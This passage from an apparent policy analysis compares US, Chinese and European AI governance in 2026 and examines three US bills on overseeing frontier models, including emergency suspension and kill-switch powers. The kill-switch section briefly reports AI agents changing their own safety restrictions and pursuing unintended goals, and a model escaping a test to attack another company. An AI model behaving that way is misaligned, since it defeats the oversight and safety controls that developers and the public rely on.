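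On paper, this is more restrained than the American letter of June 12, which cut off foreigners who were only using models on Anthropic's servers. China also published a draft first, whereas the United States used executive power and gave companies and allies no such notice.

### Comparing the words officials use

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, January 2026) compares how official texts from the European Union, the United States and China use words such as "safety" and "risk". The texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include the AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

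They joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then moved a window 15 terms wide through the texts and counted which terms appeared in it together. They scored each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that they only appear together. In the American texts, "safety" appears in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both in 14. Their score of 0.383 implies about 2,000 windows in all, of which only about two would contain both words by chance.

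In the European texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health", and "high risk" was linked to more of the other terms than any other term. The American texts tied "safety" to "robustness" and "reliability". The Chinese word *anquan* was closest to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They think governments that agree on "AI safety" may therefore mean different things by it.

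The American result is based on very little text. The window moves one term at a time, so a word that appears once falls into 15 windows, which is exactly the count for "robustness". The word most closely associated with "safety" in the American texts therefore seems to be one that officials used once. In Chinese, *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Guo and Zhang's finding that Chinese officials fuse the two ideas may partly reflect the language. Guo and Zhang also do not list all their documents. Trump had repealed Biden's order by January 2025.

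Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have already securitized AI and compare what happened next, which is the larger limitation for measuring securitization. Their method can show how officials describe safety in public, which might help negotiators. It cannot show who decides whether a company may release a model, and it would miss a classified threshold. Guo and Zhang warn that officials may not follow their own texts.

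### Why the EU looks less securitized

The AI Act, which advocates of early regulation would like to credit, is only one possible explanation for the EU's calmer approach. The EU also has few frontier labs, so a security agency would have less to take over. And its member states control their own armies and intelligence services, so the EU has no equivalent of the NSA to put in charge. The European officials most likely to treat AI as a national-security matter work for national governments, so comparing EU institutions with the American federal government leaves them out.

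The British case helps a little to separate these explanations. Britain has few frontier labs apart from Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, but its government still turned its AI institute toward security and sought inspection powers through a cybersecurity bill. So a shortage of labs does not by itself keep AI out of security politics. But unlike the EU, Britain has no AI Act and has its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, so the comparison can't show whether the law or the division of powers matters more.

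Comparing EU member states would be a better test of the preventing claim. If French or German security agencies took charge of frontier AI while the Act was in force, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The Act's military exemption leaves them some legal room to do so. Until someone makes that comparison, the EU's example gives the claim only weak support.

### Europe's search for its own models

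In June 2026, the most immediate pressure on Europe came from its ally, the United States. According to RUSI, the cutoff of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. Microsoft had earlier promised European customers that it would challenge in court an order to suspend its services in Europe, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the June restriction, which lasted 18 days.

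The European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package. It includes an open-source strategy to develop AI tools in Europe and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to build infrastructure for frontier models. Officials must have been working on the package for months, so the cutoff probably helped justify it but did not cause it.

In Britain, a coalition that includes the defense contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". A project that began as protection against American decisions could therefore tie AI more closely to the armed forces than buying it from an American company did. If Europe gets its own frontier labs, its governments will also be able to nationalize them.

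Countries outside Europe may turn to China instead. Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei promotes DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable American restrictions make such models more attractive. American controls would then help China in the competition that American officials fear losing.

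### Whether talks could lower the pressure

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), some former American officials valued the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. This information could calm officials who had overestimated China, but it would alarm any who learned that China was more capable than they had thought.

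China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

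The two governments used different names for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The difference is probably harmless, but the channel will work only if both sides mean the same thing by an "incident". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

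Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

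After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was meanwhile tightening a ban on Chinese companies.

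Bessent and China's commerce ministry, rather than the two militaries, have publicly represented their governments in the AI talks, which is mildly encouraging. A working alert channel could also keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which might prevent a shock that leads governments to seize control. But neither government has agreed to limit what it builds or to let the other check. After Shenzhen, officials can still argue for reserving the best models for the security agencies because China might get ahead.

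## Proposals for putting US oversight of AI into law

Three bills introduced since September 2025 would each give a different federal department legal power over frontier models. In the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would empower the Commerce Department, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would empower the Department of Homeland Security. In the Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to require testing, would empower the Energy Department.

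None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and said two weeks later that Congress had to pass it this year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* recorded no action after that. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

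| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, through CISA's director | Energy secretary |
| Standard | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | A listed kind of incident has happened | No pass mark, and classified tests |
| Appeal | A hearing at Commerce, then a court once an order is final | The department, or a federal appeals court within 60 days | No special procedure |
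| Information collected | Safety plans, incident reports, outside assessments | Incident reports, and evidence gathered by subpoena or inspection | Code, training data and weights on request |
| Who else may use it | Justice Department and participating states, with no clear bar on intelligence agencies | No limit on sharing within the government | No limit on sharing within the government |
| Emergency power | Suspend a model for 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods | Restrict or shut down a model, with no end date | None |

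### Licensed evaluators and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft from June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The July bill drops the draft's sections on the workforce and research and focuses on catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk that, in a single incident, a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

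Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside evaluator licensed by Commerce. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted records and judge whether its precautions are adequate. It would report to Commerce at least every six months, and the company would publish a redacted version of the report. The assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which Trump's June order leaves out.

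Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls this the most promising proposal so far, because evaluators can update their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards. The weakness is that each company would choose and pay its own evaluator. Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's license if a model it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the company had failed to fix it. But evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits, so the threat of losing their licenses would have to be their main incentive to evaluate models carefully. An under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary without a Senate vote, would control the licenses.

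The bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary judgment that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That first order could last 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, but Commerce would hold it and could take 30 days to decide. Until the order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The June restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the bill could end before a court ruled on it.

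Each order to a company would have to describe the danger, any available fix and the conditions for lifting the restriction. Congress would get a copy within three days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export law for that purpose, and a company could sue if the department tried. This is the most direct attempt in any of the bills to stop officials from using a harsher law instead.

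The clause's protection, though, depends heavily on why officials act. An official worried about foreign access, or about a danger too small to count as catastrophic, could still use export law, so companies might have less protection when the danger is minor than when it is grave. A court could reject a false reason, but that would take time. The clause also covers only restrictions, so it would not have stopped Hegseth from threatening to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so the bill would do little about military or intelligence use.

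### The kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, slow it down or cut off particular users. After a "covered incident", the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to use that ability, but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The act would apply to systems whose computing cost more than $100 million and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

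Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or changing its safety restrictions without permission. AI agents already do such things on a small scale, so officials could usually find an incident easily. But the bill requires a proportionate response, and a court could enforce that requirement.

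However, the bill would not have covered the June jailbreak if nothing had yet gone wrong, and the public knows of nothing that had. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion applies to a model that escapes from a test and attacks another company, as happened shortly before Lieu introduced the bill.

The appeal rules are almost the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's. A company could appeal to the D.C. Circuit immediately, but the order would have no expiry date and would stay in force until the court or the department lifted it. Combining immediate court review with an expiry date would protect companies better than either bill does.

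The bill's provision on users would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service. The secretary could order suspensions only after an incident, but a security department would then have a working way to cut off individual users. The bill's procedure is not exclusive, so the government would keep its existing powers and gain this one.

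Moran has also proposed a simple reporting law for AI safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). This law would involve much less control, and investigators could still learn from the reports.

### Testing, and a plan for nationalization

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would bar a company from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it took part in the Energy Department's testing program and gave the department whatever it requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A company that met these conditions could legally release a model even if it did very badly on the tests.

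The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) finds this clause ominous. The clause does not authorize anyone to nationalize a company, and Congress would still have to provide the money and the legal power. But if officials in a crisis use the plans they already have, writing a plan makes a takeover easier. The department would also have the models' weights, staff who understood them, and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

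The clause is defensible because officials can draft such plans in secret anyway, and Congress might prefer to see the options before an emergency. The case for it would be stronger if the bill also required the department to plan for keeping AI companies under civilian control, or to say how a nationalized company would return to private hands.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, regards the bill's testing program as a good start. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that the program should also cover training and internal use. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a security blog, predicts that the duty to provide information would turn into active regulation. That seems likely, since the bill requires the department to recommend licensing rules within a year. A broader draft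 from Senator Blackburn's office includes a testing program of the same name, so the idea could survive even if this bill lapses.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department could not change which models it covered until Congress enacted a resolution approving the change. By contrast, Homeland Security could rewrite the kill switch bill's definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would prevent it from expanding its own authority, but also from responding if much cheaper models became just as dangerous.

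### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed choosing which companies to regulate by characteristics such as their spending on AI research, instead of choosing which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. A training threshold can miss a model that becomes much more capable when it gets more computing power to work on each question. Some dangers also come from how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its models' weights, rather than from any single model.

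The paper is mainly about whom to regulate, so it largely leaves appeals and emergency powers to lawmakers. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the paper's idea by using revenue and spending to decide which developers face the heaviest duties.

Regulating the company has a disadvantage for people who fear a government takeover, because the regulator would learn much of what an agency would need to know to run the company. Tests of a finished model mostly reveal what the model can do. A regulator that examines the whole company also learns how it protects its secrets, who makes decisions and how it uses its own models.

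### Amodei's plans and the charge of capture

Amodei's June plan left open whether the testers would be a government agency or private organizations authorized by the government, an arrangement close to the FRONTIER Act's. Amodei also expected that stricter rules might be needed if AI systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

By November, Amodei wanted to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, though Amodei opposes a general pause. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the wait as a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier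 Essay*, 2026).

These powers would reach further into a company than those in the June plan, which concentrated on deployment. Evaluators with the same access as employees might notice a dangerous model months before release. But if they worked for the government, they would closely resemble the monitors that Cheng and Katzke listed among the tools of soft nationalization. An independent employer and strict limits on what evaluators could pass on would reduce the risk of their being used that way, without making them less useful for safety.

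Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In October, he had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sacks feared that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Congress could meet that objection by setting a high spending threshold.

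The suspicion that the company in front wants to slow the race is harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning commercially and preparing to go public. A waiting period would slow Anthropic too, but it might also make the company harder to overtake. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged in September that his support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. Karpf accepts that the race needs rules but doesn't want the industry to police itself, which is a good reason for legislators to take the proposals seriously and write the details themselves.

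The Republican leadership has so far shown little interest in putting AI oversight into law. Speaker Johnson said in September that companies were responsible for making AI safe, and Sacks told Amodei that the labs could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The November proposals also met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

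### Proposals to limit or expand presidential power

The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model's release, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever law officials used, so officials could not avoid them by giving a different reason for the restriction. That would close the main gap in the FRONTIER Act. The safeguards would also cover freely downloadable models.

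The override would be the weakest safeguard. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. A restriction that expired after a few weeks unless Congress approved it would avoid this problem, because Congress would not have to act to end it.

Other writers want the president to do more. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national-security responsibility, not a private business decision. Their point is serious because a company bears only part of the harm if China steals its model. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for his government project.

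Measures to protect AI labs from theft would bring different degrees of state control. Warning a lab about spies or helping it test its defenses would leave the company in charge. Binding security standards would increase state control moderately, and courts could review them if Congress put them in a statute. Government vetting of employees would go further, because officials could decide who works on the most important models. Moving research to government sites or classifying it would go further still, because outsiders could no longer see much of what the lab did. If a president took these steps under existing powers, no new statute would limit the steps to preventing theft.

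### What the states can and cannot do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft adopted and expanded the idea of outside audits.

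These laws regulate companies, and states have almost no power over federal security agencies. California cannot stop the Commerce Department from using export law or tell the NSA how to choose models for testing. A valid federal order overrides a conflicting state law, which is why South Dakota failed to block telephone rate increases in 1919.

The laws can still help indirectly. Courts, reporters and Congress could compare a published framework or audit with an official's claim that a model was dangerous. State officials also do not work for the president, so the White House would not control them even if it took control of CAISI.

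Members of Congress and President Trump have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

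The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. It would stop states from enforcing their own rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of all three state laws. States could still protect consumers and children, and their attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. Uniform standards would benefit companies, but the country would then depend on one regulator. If a later president weakened or redirected that regulator, states could not make up for it with their own laws.

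### Design features that make a barrier or a tool

Limits on sharing data would do the most to keep a civilian regulator from equipping security agencies. None of the three bills clearly includes them. The FRONTIER Act restricts incident reports to personnel with a "specific need to know", but does not exclude NSA analysts. A stronger law would let the regulator pass on warnings about attacks, but require a court order for sharing model weights, security plans or staff records. It could also require a public count of such transfers. Congress could lift these limits in a crisis, but it would have to vote to do so. It lifted similar limits in 1942, when it allowed the Census Bureau to share confidential records for the war effort.

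Using evaluators outside government helps for a similar reason, because the most sensitive material can stay with them and the company. The FRONTIER Act weakens this protection by letting Commerce and the Justice Department demand the unredacted reports and supporting material. Evaluators could also act as a check on the government if the law required officials to get an evaluator's opinion before or soon after suspending a model. The bill requires evaluators to report imminent dangers to the commerce secretary, but the secretary can act without consulting them.

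Expiry dates work best on individual orders. An end date for a whole program is less reliable because Congress can keep renewing it, as it has done dozens of times with the Defense Production Act. A regulator can also lose its authority at a bad time if Congress misses a renewal deadline, leaving only the security agencies able to act.

A closed list of emergency powers would name the dangers that justify an order, the actions officials may take and the laws they may not use instead. Vague language, such as "public peril or disaster" in the 1912 radio licenses, leaves the dangers undefined. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a closed list, but it would need to cover every restriction on a model's release, whatever the reason, and orders that force a company to supply or retrain a model.

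These limits would have drawbacks. A regulator that could not share data quickly might leave the NSA unaware of an attack, and a narrow list could omit a danger nobody had foreseen. For such dangers, Congress could grant a general power that lasts perhaps a few days and that officials could renew only with a judge's approval. That seems safer than a broad power that lasts for months.

### Whether a determined president would comply

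The most obvious objection is that a president determined to control AI would ignore these laws. Officials could classify the evidence, pressure a company in private, or claim that the Constitution gives the president the power to act. Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic did some damage before a court blocked it.

But most officials do not openly defy clear laws and court orders, and companies, banks and employees behave differently when they know an order is illegal. Truman gave back the steel mills after losing in court, and a narrowly worded statute helped Anthropic get Hegseth's ban blocked. A statute is much less useful against secret pressure, since a company that expects favors or fears retaliation may never sue. Protecting whistleblowers and requiring officials to record every request to delay a model would make such pressure easier to discover.

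A president can also veto these limits. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation but sees the need to survive a veto as a chance for a lighter law. A president would also have reason to accept the parts of a bill that create emergency powers and fight the parts that limit them, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to enact the limits over a veto.
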